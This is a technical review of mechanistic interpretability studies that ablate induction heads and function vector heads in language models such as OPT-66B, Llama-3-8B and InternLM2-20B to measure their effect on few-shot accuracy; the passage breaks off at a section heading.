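# Ablating induction heads in pretrained language models and the effect on few-shot accuracy

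## Induction heads, function vector heads and how a head is ablated

A large language model can learn a new task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and much of the work on explaining it has focused on induction heads. An attention head is a small unit inside the model that carries information from one position in a text to another, and a model with seven or eight billion parameters has about a thousand of them. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a model's input and output. An induction head is an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's probability. Induction heads are a common example in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu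 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses them as a case study in three chapters.

Researchers test whether in-context learning depends on induction heads by ablating them, which means disabling the heads in a trained model and measuring how much worse it performs. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed between 1% and 3% of the heads in two models, and accuracy on ordinary language tasks fell close to its level without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied twelve models and found that in the larger ones, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as a different group, the function vector heads, stayed in place. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team picks its heads and what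 it means by disabling them.

### An attention head and a few-shot prompt

A few-shot prompt holds some solved examples and then a question of the same kind, for instance:

> France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru: Lima. Italy:

A model that has inferred the pattern continues with "Rome". No instruction in the prompt mentions capitals, so the model must infer it from the three pairs alone. Few-shot accuracy is the share of such queries that a model answers correctly when the prompt contains a few solved examples. Experiments tend to use more than three pairs; Yin and Steinhardt use ten.

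Inside a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, every token position has its own vector (a long list of numbers), and each layer of the model adds something to that vector. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. In the notation of Crosbie and Shutova, the output of one head is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x W_{QK} x^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right) x W_{OV}$$

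Here $x$ stacks the vectors of all the tokens, one per row. The matrix $W_{QK}$ gives every pair of positions a matching score, and $d_h$, the head's internal dimension, only sets the scale. The mask $M$ is minus infinity wherever a position would attend to a later one, and zero elsewhere. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the attention weight from the last colon in the prompt to "Lima" is 0.6, the head's output at that colon is a weighted average in which "Lima" counts for 60%. The second matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to, so where a head attends and what it writes are separable.

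The heads of a layer work side by side, and their outputs simply add up. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the vector at the last token after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ and $m_\ell$ that of the layer's other main component, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. This sum is what makes ablation practicable. An experimenter can strike out or alter a single $a_{\ell j}$ and leave every other term in that layer alone, though the layers above will then receive an input that differs from the usual one.

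### Prefix matching and copying

Induction heads complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In Crosbie and Shutova's example, a text contains "vintage cars" and later repeats the word "vintage". In a step called prefix matching, the head attends from the second "vintage" to "cars", the token that followed the first "vintage". It then raises the probability of "cars" as the next word, which is called copying. This works for any A and B, including sequences that were not in the training data.

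Prefix matching takes more than one head. An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, the current one and the candidate, so the vector at "cars" must already contain information about the word before it. A head in an earlier layer supplies this by copying information about each token into the next position, and the induction head compares the current "vintage" with it. Standard models with a single layer therefore have no induction heads, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They also saw signs of a second route to the same behaviour in GPT-2, through the model's encoding of position. Because it is much harder to trace a mechanism through the weights of a large model with MLPs, they define an induction head by its behaviour, as a head that shows both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

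The last token of the running prompt is a colon, and the tokens that followed earlier colons are "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima". A head that applied the rule literally would raise the probability of these three wrong capitals. If induction heads help here, they must do something other than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some heads match an A with something merely similar to it. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that met the strict definition on random tokens and also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number stands for a combination of categories (a month with a fruit, a colour with an animal). From the colons, this head placed about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute much to few-shot accuracy. However, Olsson and colleagues observed only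 where one head attends and did not remove it to see whether the model's answers got worse.

### The prefix-matching score

To rank heads, experimenters measure prefix matching on random tokens. With real text, a head might attend to a word because it fits the sentence; with random tokens only the repetition can guide it. Let the sequence be $r_1 \dots r_n$ followed by an identical copy $r'_1 \dots r'_n$. The prefix-matching score, which Yin and Steinhardt call the induction score, is the average attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token after its earlier occurrence:

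$$S_I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

For example, the sequence A B C A B C has $n = 3$, and a head might have the following invented attention weights from the second copy.

| From | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) | B (5) | C (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| B (5) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |
| C (6) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

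In the sequence A B C A B C, each repeated token should attend to the token that followed its first occurrence. The second A attends to the first B with weight 0.80, the second B to the first C with weight 0.70, and the second C to the second A with weight 0.60. The head's score is the mean of these weights, (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would have weights of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 and score about 0.21. That score is so high only because the sequence is short. Yin and Steinhardt average over 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated once, and an even spread would score roughly 0.014 on those.

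Crosbie and Shutova use a 50-token sequence that appears four times, leave out the most common and rarest tokens, and average the scores over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, about 3% of the heads score 0.3 or more, and some score as high as 0.98. No natural threshold separates induction heads from the rest, so researchers take the top 1% or 2% of the ranking.

The prefix-matching score measures only the first half of the definition. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that it is a proxy, but argue that high scores single out induction heads, whereas many irrelevant heads are good at copying. That is mostly right, but Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads in their larger models that scored well on prefix matching and negatively on copying. These heads attended to the expected token and made it less likely. Ranking heads by prefix matching alone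 would include them among the induction heads.

### Function vector heads

Todd and colleagues started from few-shot prompts instead, and looked for heads whose output conveys which task the examples demonstrate. They collected more than 40 simple tasks, including antonyms, English–French translation and the country–capital task from the running example. They scored one head at a time.

First they run the model on many correct prompts for a task $t$, each with different countries, and keep the prompts on which the model ranks the right answer highest. They record the head's output at the last token of each and take the average, $\bar a^t$. Whatever is peculiar to Italy or to Japan should largely cancel out, and whatever the prompts have in common remains. Next they spoil the examples by shuffling the labels:

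> France: Lima. Japan: Paris. Peru: Tokyo. Italy:

The pairs no longer exhibit any consistent relation, and the probability of "Rome" drops. Finally they run the spoiled prompt $\tilde p$ again, this time with the head's output replaced by $\bar a^t$, and note how much of the correct answer's probability comes back. With $f(\cdot)[y]$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$, the function vector score on that prompt is

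$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If "Rome" had a probability of 0.20 after the shuffled examples and 0.26 with the head's average output put back, the score would be 0.06. Todd and colleagues average this score over prompts and then over tasks, so a head that helps only with capitals will not rank high. The top-ranked heads are the function vector heads, attention heads whose average output on a task's prompts helps the model perform that task even when the examples are uninformative.

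*Causality ≠ Invariance*, a 2026 paper that computes the same score, reports that only a few heads have a measurable effect. The distribution peaks at zero and has a long tail to the right. Todd and colleagues took the top ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and added up their average outputs for a task to get what they call a function vector. They then added this vector to the model's internal state at the last token, about a third of the way up the layers, and averaged the results over six tasks. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. On prompts with shuffled labels, it rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. Accuracy started higher on these prompts because shuffled examples still reveal something, if only the kind of word the answer should be. These figures cover only the queries that GPT-J gets right with ten proper examples,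 so they show how much of its existing ability the vector restores.

The function vector heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima" in the prompt above). An induction head would also attend to these answers from the last colon. But some function vector heads do not behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens. The two groups are distinct but related, which makes it harder to remove one without affecting the other.

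Prefix matching and function vector scores also measure different things. A prefix matching score measures where a head attends on meaningless text, regardless of whether the head affects any answer. A function vector score measures how much a head changes the probability of a correct answer on a few-shot task, which is close to what an ablation study measures. Ablating function vector heads can therefore be expected to lower accuracy more than ablating induction heads, but this is not guaranteed. A head's output can help when inserted into a corrupted prompt and still be unnecessary in an intact one, where other heads may provide the same information.

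### Disabling a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, so the head adds nothing at any position. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps the part of the output that is the same on every text and removes only what is specific to the current prompt. The experimenter chooses the reference set. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over long passages assembled from MNLI, a collection of English sentences from ten genres, while Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their own few-shot tasks.

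A third method replaces the head's output with that of another, randomly chosen head, so that later layers receive a realistic vector with the wrong content. Yin and Steinhardt call this "random ablation", a term that is easily confused with the random-head control described below.

Attention knockout is more selective because it only blocks a head from attending to chosen positions. The experimenter sets the entries of the mask $M$ for those positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. In the running prompt, a knockout aimed at induction would stop the last colon from attending to "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima" but would still let it attend to "Peru" or the full stops. If this hurts performance as much as removing the whole head, the head was probably useful because of that attention pattern. The measured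 effect can depend on which of these methods is used.

An ablation result means little without a random-head control, in which the experimenter ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. Any ablation disturbs the vectors that later layers receive, which can itself lower accuracy. Suppose that accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 60% without the top induction heads and 85% without as many random ones. Removing any heads at all then accounts for 5 of the 30 lost points, and only the other 25 are evidence that induction heads matter. If ablating the random heads had lowered accuracy to 62%, the experiment would have given almost no evidence about induction heads.

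Randomly chosen control heads can also mislead, because layers differ in importance and induction heads are unevenly spread across them. Crosbie and Shutova therefore match the control heads to the induction heads by layer. When they ablate three induction heads in layer 24, they also draw three control heads at random from that layer. Any remaining difference between the two ablations is much harder to attribute to the layer.

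### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

The other choice concerns what to measure after the ablation. Few-shot accuracy counts right answers on a set of tasks. The older measure uses running text and has no tasks in it. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on, since the model has more context to draw on. The token-loss difference is the amount by which it falls between an early and a late position:

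$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and the 500th token over many texts. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced this particular measure, subtract the other way round and call the result the "in-context learning score"; Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign, so that higher is better, and proposed the plainer name because the old one suggests few-shot learning.

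Few-shot accuracy can rise without a change in $\Delta$. The prompt about capitals ends after about fourteen tokens, well before the 50th, so whatever lets a model answer "Rome" there might not affect $\Delta$. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, $\Delta$ was also nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. It was about 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The large models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens, and the subtraction removes that part.

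### The first ablations, in small models

Olsson and colleagues used this measure in 2022 for the experiments that made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning. They trained twelve small transformers, with one to six layers and twelve heads in each layer. Six had only attention heads, and the other six also had MLPs, as ordinary language models do. The team ablated the heads one at a time at 200 points during each model's training and measured the loss each time on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens.

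They used a modified form of zero ablation. In a first run they recorded the attention weights of every head. In a second run they set one head's output to zero and forced all the other heads to keep their attention weights from the first run. The ablation could thus change what later heads passed on, but not where they attended. Induction relies on an earlier head that marks each position with the preceding token. Removing that head would normally disrupt the induction head's attention, but with frozen attention weights the induction head attends as before, so the ablation doesn't measure that part of the earlier head's role.

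In attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference, from the point early in training when these heads first form until the end. The exceptions were the one-layer models, which never formed induction heads and never acquired much in-context learning. With attention weights frozen, the contributions of the heads in an attention-only model nearly add up, so the effect of ablating a single head is a fair estimate of what that head does. Models with MLPs gave similar results, but Olsson and colleagues regarded these as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. An MLP may need two heads together, or only one of the two, and in either case ablating a single head does not reveal its full importance. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads shifted the measure in the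 opposite direction.

Ablating most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more error for the context to correct, which widens the gap in loss between early and late tokens. If so, a model can get worse at prediction and score better on this measure, which is a good reason not to treat the score as evidence of skill.

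Olsson and colleagues deliberately did not measure few-shot accuracy in these ablations. They used loss over the length of a text because they considered it more general and did not want their conclusions to depend on a particular selection of tasks, though they acknowledged that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. They also did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than model size. For those models, they described the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational.

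## Pruning attention heads in OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, disabled attention heads in OPT-66B and measured its accuracy on ordinary language tasks. Their paper came out as a preprint in December 2022 and at the ACL conference in July 2023, which makes it the first large-scale case in this literature. OPT-66B is five times the size of the largest model that Olsson and colleagues had studied. Meta had released it as an open replica of GPT-3, and it was the largest publicly available language model of its type at the time. It has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, or 4,608 heads in all. The heads hold about a third of its 66 billion parameters, and the MLPs hold most of the rest.

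Bansal and colleagues used 14 tasks. Three consist of exam-style questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA) and three require common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande). The other eight come from SuperGLUE, a standard collection that includes yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and choices between two possible causes or effects (COPA). The prompts contained zero, one or five solved examples, drawn at random. The team uses the term "in-context learning" for all three settings, including the one with no examples.

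Averaged over the 14 tasks, the intact model answers 57% of the queries correctly with no examples, 57% with one and 59% with five. Because five examples add only about two points, most of the accuracy that an ablation could remove does not come from learning from examples.

### Scoring heads by gradient

The direct way to measure a head's importance is to remove it and see how much accuracy drops. This takes one evaluation per head for every task and setting. With 4,608 heads, 14 tasks and 3 settings, OPT-66B would have required nearly 200,000 evaluations. Bansal and colleagues called this infeasible in their preprint and used the direct method only for the 64 MLPs. For the heads, they used a score that takes less computation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) had adapted this score from an older technique for pruning neural networks and applied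 it to much smaller models.

Michel and colleagues multiply the output $A_h$ of each head by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone. The importance of the head is the average sensitivity of the loss to this variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule. For OPT-66B, $L$ is the model's average loss on the tokens of the correct answer, given the prompt. A single forward and backward pass over the data gives the gradient for every head, so the computation required no longer grows with the number of heads.

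Suppose the derivative for some head is −0.02 on one prompt. Turning the head down by a tenth would then raise the loss by about 0.002. If the loss kept changing at the same rate, removing the head would raise it by 0.02. On another prompt the derivative might be +0.02, so the model would do better without the head. A plain average of the two would be zero, and the head would look irrelevant. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents this, and Michel and colleagues found it crucial. However, a head that affects the answers can then score high whether or not it improves them.

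The score can also underrate heads that supply the same information, because every gradient comes from the intact model. Removing heads one at a time has the same limitation. Michel and colleagues compared the two methods for ordering heads in their own models and found that the gradient order was faster to compute and preserved performance better. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to the direct method, scoring each head by the median rise in loss when that head alone is masked. It uses the median because masking a head occasionally makes the loss jump on a few examples, which would distort a mean.

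### Removing the least important heads first

Michel and colleagues pruned attention heads in a translation model and in BERT, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They zeroed the heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that.

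Bansal and colleagues followed the same procedure in OPT-66B. They ranked the heads separately for each task and each number of examples, set the outputs of the lowest-ranked 10% to zero, measured accuracy, and then moved on to the next 10%. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed. On two of the tasks, zero-shot accuracy was higher with 70% of the heads removed than in the intact model.

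They also pruned by a single ranking for each number of examples, averaged over all tasks. These are the resulting average accuracies, in per cent:

| Heads removed | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 50% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 60% | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| 70% | 53 | 50 | 53 |

With this shared ranking, accuracy falls only slightly with up to 60% of heads pruned, then by four to seven points at 70%. That loss is more serious than it looks, because about half of the tasks offer only two answers, so guessing would score well above zero. At 70%, the model also does no better with five examples than with none. This is at most a hint, because the advantage was only two points before pruning and the averages are rounded.

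MLPs were harder to remove than attention heads. Without examples, the model could lose about 20% of its MLPs before accuracy fell, but with one or five examples the decline began at about 10%. When Bansal and colleagues pruned both kinds of component together, removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs lowered zero-shot accuracy from 57% to 52%. The same cut lowered five-shot accuracy from 59% to 46%, so the pruned model did worse with five examples than with none. The headline figure of 70% does not reflect this larger few-shot loss. For the five-shot setting, they therefore highlight a milder cut of 60% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs, which lowers accuracy by four points.

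A similar gap between attention and MLPs appeared later in Llama 2. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), dropping a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter version lowered average performance by 1.8%, while dropping MLPs did much more harm. Bansal and colleagues suspected that OPT-66B had so many removable heads because it had been trained on too little data for its size. Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers*, a summary for general readers, extends this explanation to "quite likely other prominent LLMs" and proposes repeating the analysis on newer models. The pruning results alone do not establish the cause, and the team acknowledges in the paper that it does not fully understand why most heads seem unimportant.

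The 70% figure applies only to heads chosen for their low scores. Bansal and colleagues report no random-head control, but *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) includes one for smaller models. Random pruning lowered GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 0.61 to 0.20. Pruning guided by the task did far less damage, so a model with many dispensable heads can still depend heavily on particular ones.

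### Agreement between rankings

To see whether different tasks rely on the same heads, Bansal and colleagues compared the tasks' head rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With five examples in the prompt, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.47, which suggests moderate agreement. The lowest values all involved ReCoRD, a reading task with long passages. Every correlation was statistically significant, but with 4,608 heads anything above about 0.04 would be, so the size of the correlations is more informative.

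The rankings for different tasks may be more similar among the most important heads. In the zero-shot setting, ReCoRD's ranking had a correlation of only 0.13 with those of COPA and Winogrande, yet its top 30% of heads overlapped with theirs by 71% and 76%, compared with 30% expected by chance. These numbers are hard to reconcile, since a 71% overlap would produce a correlation of nearly 0.4 if the order were random within the top 30% and within the rest. The published coefficients may therefore understate how similar the rankings are.

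Bansal and colleagues also tested the shared ranking on two tasks that were not used to make it. On MathQA, its accuracy was within one or two points of that from a ranking made for the task. But accuracy stayed between about 20% and 26%, and MathQA has five answer options, so the model was hardly better than guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The shared ranking transferred less well to LAMBADA, where the intact model does much better.

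The comparison across numbers of examples is more relevant to in-context learning. Averaged over the tasks, the five-shot ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the one-shot ranking and 0.37 with the zero-shot ranking. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that a common set of heads is responsible for in-context learning. But the zero-shot ranking, which involves no examples, matches the five-shot ranking almost as well as the one-shot ranking does. It is therefore at least as plausible that the score mostly identifies heads that the model needs to understand the question and choose an answer, whether or not it learns anything from examples.

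### Do the important heads match prefixes?

The team then looked for induction heads by giving every head two scores. They computed the prefix-matching score on 100 random sequences of 25 to 223 tokens, each repeated four times. For the copying score, they fed random tokens directly through a head and measured how strongly its output favoured the token it attended to most over the other tokens it could attend to. A small set of heads, all in the upper half of the model, had high prefix-matching scores. More heads had high copying scores. The few heads that scored high on both are plausible induction heads.

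Bansal and colleagues then asked how these scores relate to importance. They defined the model's total prefix-matching capacity as the sum of the scores $S_h$ of all its heads, and calculated the share that remains after pruning:

$$R(p) = \frac{\sum_{h \in K_p} S_h}{\sum_{h} S_h}$$

where $K_p$ is the set of heads left once the least important fraction $p$ has gone. If importance had nothing to do with prefix matching, pruning 40% of the heads would remove about 40% of the capacity, and $R$ would fall along a straight line. In fact, much of the capacity survived the removal of the first 20% of heads, and the decline became steep only after 40%. Unimportant heads thus tend to have low prefix-matching scores. The heads that are important with examples in the prompt also had somewhat higher scores than those that are important without them, as one would expect if induction heads help a model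 use examples.

The total copying score, by contrast, fell quickly and steadily from the first heads removed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites this nearly straight decline as evidence that almost all heads can copy. That would follow if Bansal and colleagues had removed the heads in order of copying score, as the 2025 paper states, but they removed them in order of importance. The decline therefore shows only that copying and importance are roughly unrelated, since a minority of strong copiers scattered evenly through the importance ranking would also produce it.

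Bansal and colleagues conclude from the prefix-matching curve that induction heads are capable of sophisticated behaviour on real tasks, and that this supports Olsson and colleagues' argument about their generality. But the curve shows only that heads which match prefixes on random tokens also tend to influence answers, and that influence could come from something else these heads do. Yin and Steinhardt later argued that part of it comes from heads that also behave like function vector heads. The pruning data also weaken the conclusion, because between 40% and 60% of heads removed, prefix-matching capacity was already falling steeply while average five-shot accuracy fell only from 58% to 57%. At least part of that capacity was therefore unnecessary for these tasks, although the strongest induction heads may have been among those left.

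To find out what induction heads contribute, researchers have to remove only those heads. Bansal and colleagues did not do this, and they state in their limitations that they "do not claim a causal link". Yin and Steinhardt nevertheless list the paper among those showing that removing induction heads harms few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova more accurately say that it found some overlap but did not directly assess what the induction heads contribute.

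### Why 70% and 1% are compatible

Crosbie and Shutova found in two other models that removing 1% of heads wipes out most of the benefit of examples. This is compatible with the claim that a model can lose 70% of its heads, provided the essential 1% is not among them. In OPT-66B, pruning 70% removes about 3,226 heads and leaves 1,382, while 1% is 46 heads. All 46 could easily be among the 1,382 left, and the order of pruning makes any head that strongly affects the answers likely to remain.

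Suppose a model has 100 attention heads, of which 70 do nothing useful, 29 help it understand questions, and one is responsible for everything it learns from examples in the prompt. Pruning the least important heads first removes the 70 without reducing accuracy. Removing the one head that learns from examples eliminates the model's entire gain from them. Neither experiment predicts the result of the other, because they remove different heads.

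Another difference is that Bansal and colleagues measured total accuracy, whereas Crosbie and Shutova measured how much examples add to it. On the 14 tasks, five examples raise the intact OPT-66B's average accuracy by about two points. If pruning had destroyed only the model's ability to learn from examples, average five-shot accuracy would have fallen from 59% to about 57%, which would still have counted as a minimal decline.

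## Removing the top induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Examples added little to OPT-66B's accuracy on the tasks Bansal and colleagues used. Crosbie and Shutova built tasks on which ten examples can add 40 points or more, and removed only the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Their study is the strongest evidence in this literature that few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

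### Choosing and removing the heads

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and InternLM2-20B, an open model, has 2,304 in 48 layers. Crosbie and Shutova picked InternLM2-20B because it does very well on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to retrieve one piece of information from a long text. They saw this task as similar to what induction heads do, since those heads also look for something earlier in the text. Removing induction heads did less damage in InternLM2-20B than in Llama-3-8B, even though a model chosen for this reason might be expected to depend on them more than most.

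They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2. In Llama, removing the top 3% eliminates nearly every head that clearly tends to match prefixes. The ranking uses no few-shot prompts, so nobody could have tuned the choice of heads to the tasks.

They used mean ablation in the main experiments, though zero ablation gave broadly similar results. They drew the control heads from the same layers. They repeated each condition with three draws of examples. The random ablations also used three draws of heads, making nine runs. They do not state whether a random draw could include some of the induction heads. If it could, the control slightly overstates the harm from removing other heads, and the true contrast is a little larger than reported.

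### Letter patterns and word pairs

The prompts for the artificial tasks begin with an instruction to classify some sequences and to use the examples as a guide. Nothing in the instruction describes the classes, and the labels "Foo" and "Bar" give no hint. In the repetition task, a sequence of four letters belongs to the class Foo if its first two letters occur again in the same order:

> T K T K: Foo. R B W M: Bar. C N C N: Foo. H D H D:

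The correct answer is "Foo". In the recursion task, the Foo sequences repeat a single letter at the end (V D D D), and in the centre-embedding task they mirror two letters around a middle one (X B V B X). The Bar sequences are random letters in all three tasks. Each task has 500 sequences, half in each class.

Other tasks use pairs of words. In one, Foo stands for a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") and Bar for a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier"). A variant pairs vegetables with vehicles and body parts with musical instruments. Such pairs are rare in ordinary writing, so a model will have seen few of them in training.

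Crosbie and Shutova also kept the two-class prompts free of near-copies of the query. If the query is "mango shark", the prompt can't contain "mango monkey". An induction head that matches only identical tokens would then find no earlier "mango". To help at that word, the head would have to match "mango" to the similar word "grape" and attend to whatever followed "grape", which they call a "fuzzy" version of prefix matching.

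In the two-class tasks, the model can identify the class from the first word alone, because every pair starting with a fruit is labeled "Foo" and every pair starting with a piece of furniture is labeled "Bar". The four-class version adds pairs in which a fruit precedes a profession or a piece of furniture precedes an animal, with the extra labels "Mur" and "Res", so the model has to use both words.

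Crosbie and Shutova take the possible label with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model that can't tell the classes apart will therefore get about 50% with two classes and 25% with four. Without examples, both intact models score close to chance, as expected when the labels are arbitrary, so nearly all accuracy above chance on these tasks must come from the examples.

### Accuracy on the pattern tasks

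The table shows accuracy in per cent for both models. The word pairs are those with fruit, animals, furniture and professions.

| Model and task | Examples | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, recursion | 10 | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, word pairs, two classes | 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 51.6 | 78.8 |
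| Llama, word pairs, two classes | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four classes | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 10 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two classes | 10 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four classes | 20 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

With ten examples, the intact Llama classifies 91.3% of the repetition sequences correctly. Removing about ten induction heads lowers this by 31.6 percentage points, to 59.7%, while removing as many random heads from the same layers lowers it by 5.4 points. The loss of heads in general therefore doesn't explain the remaining 26.2 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because an accuracy near 60% on 500 queries has a standard error of about two points in a single run.

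Removing 3% of the heads lowers Llama's accuracy on the same task to 51.5%. Random ablation also does more harm at this size, lowering accuracy by 11.6 points, so the difference from the control grows only to 28.2 points. It could hardly have grown more, because Llama's accuracy had fallen to chance.

On word pairs with two classes and ten examples, removing 1% of the heads has little effect. Llama's accuracy drops from 99.4% to 96.2%, and from 99.4% to 94.9% on the variant with vegetables and body parts. These tasks depend on induction heads to some extent, because removing 3% lowers accuracy to 69.4% and 67.2%, while random ablations of that size lower it by less than two points. In their text, Crosbie and Shutova give 18.3% as the largest loss on these tasks, but that number comes from the knockout experiment. Their table of results gives losses of 30.0 and 32.2 points for removing the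 heads. With only five examples, the 1% ablation reduces accuracy by 11.0 and 12.5 points. Perhaps ten examples of an easy task give the model more than enough information, so that the heads ranked just below the top 1% can compensate. The four-class version is harder and loses more accuracy from the 1% ablation, even with 20 examples.

InternLM2 shows the same contrast between induction heads and random heads, but it keeps more of its ability. On the repetition task, its accuracy falls to 73.4% without the top 1% of induction heads and 72.5% without the top 3%, both far above chance, so something other than its 69 strongest prefix-matching heads must support those answers. On the four-class word pairs, accuracy falls from 67.9% without the top 1% to 41.3% without the top 3%. The number of heads an experimenter has to remove therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

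### What the model answers after the ablation

An accuracy of 50% on two balanced classes can come from guessing or from giving every sequence the same label. Crosbie and Shutova report only overall accuracy for these tasks, which doesn't distinguish between the two. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui rebuilt the same kinds of task for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, and measured recall, the share of sequences in a class that the model labels correctly, separately for each class.

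Removing the top 3% of induction heads reduced recall on the repetition sequences by 76.7 points with ten examples, while recall on the random sequences rose by 14.5 points. The pattern was similar for recursion (down 77.1, up 18.7) and centre-embedding (down 75.4, up 37.9). The ablated model failed to recognise the patterns and labelled more sequences "Bar" (patternless). This fits the idea that induction heads help detect repeated structure. The drop in overall accuracy understates the change for pattern sequences, because the gain on random sequences offsets part of the loss.

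The two studies agree less about the smaller ablation. Doan and colleagues describe the effect of removing 1% as modest, whereas Llama-3-8B lost between 24 and 32 points on the letter tasks in the other study. Unlike that study, Doan and colleagues set the heads' attention weights to zero and score the token the model produces next, so an answer that is neither "Foo" nor "Bar" counts as wrong. They also saw broken outputs after removing induction heads, which a comparison of label probabilities would not show.

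*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* also criticises the original word pairs, because the class without the "pattern" has its own pattern, furniture followed by professions. Doan and colleagues drew that class's pairs at random from four mismatched combinations. Removing 3% of the heads still lowered recall on the pattern class by 53 to 63 points, so the result doesn't depend on the other class having a consistent pattern. However, the shortcut remains, because the first word still identifies the class.

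### The benefit of examples on language tasks

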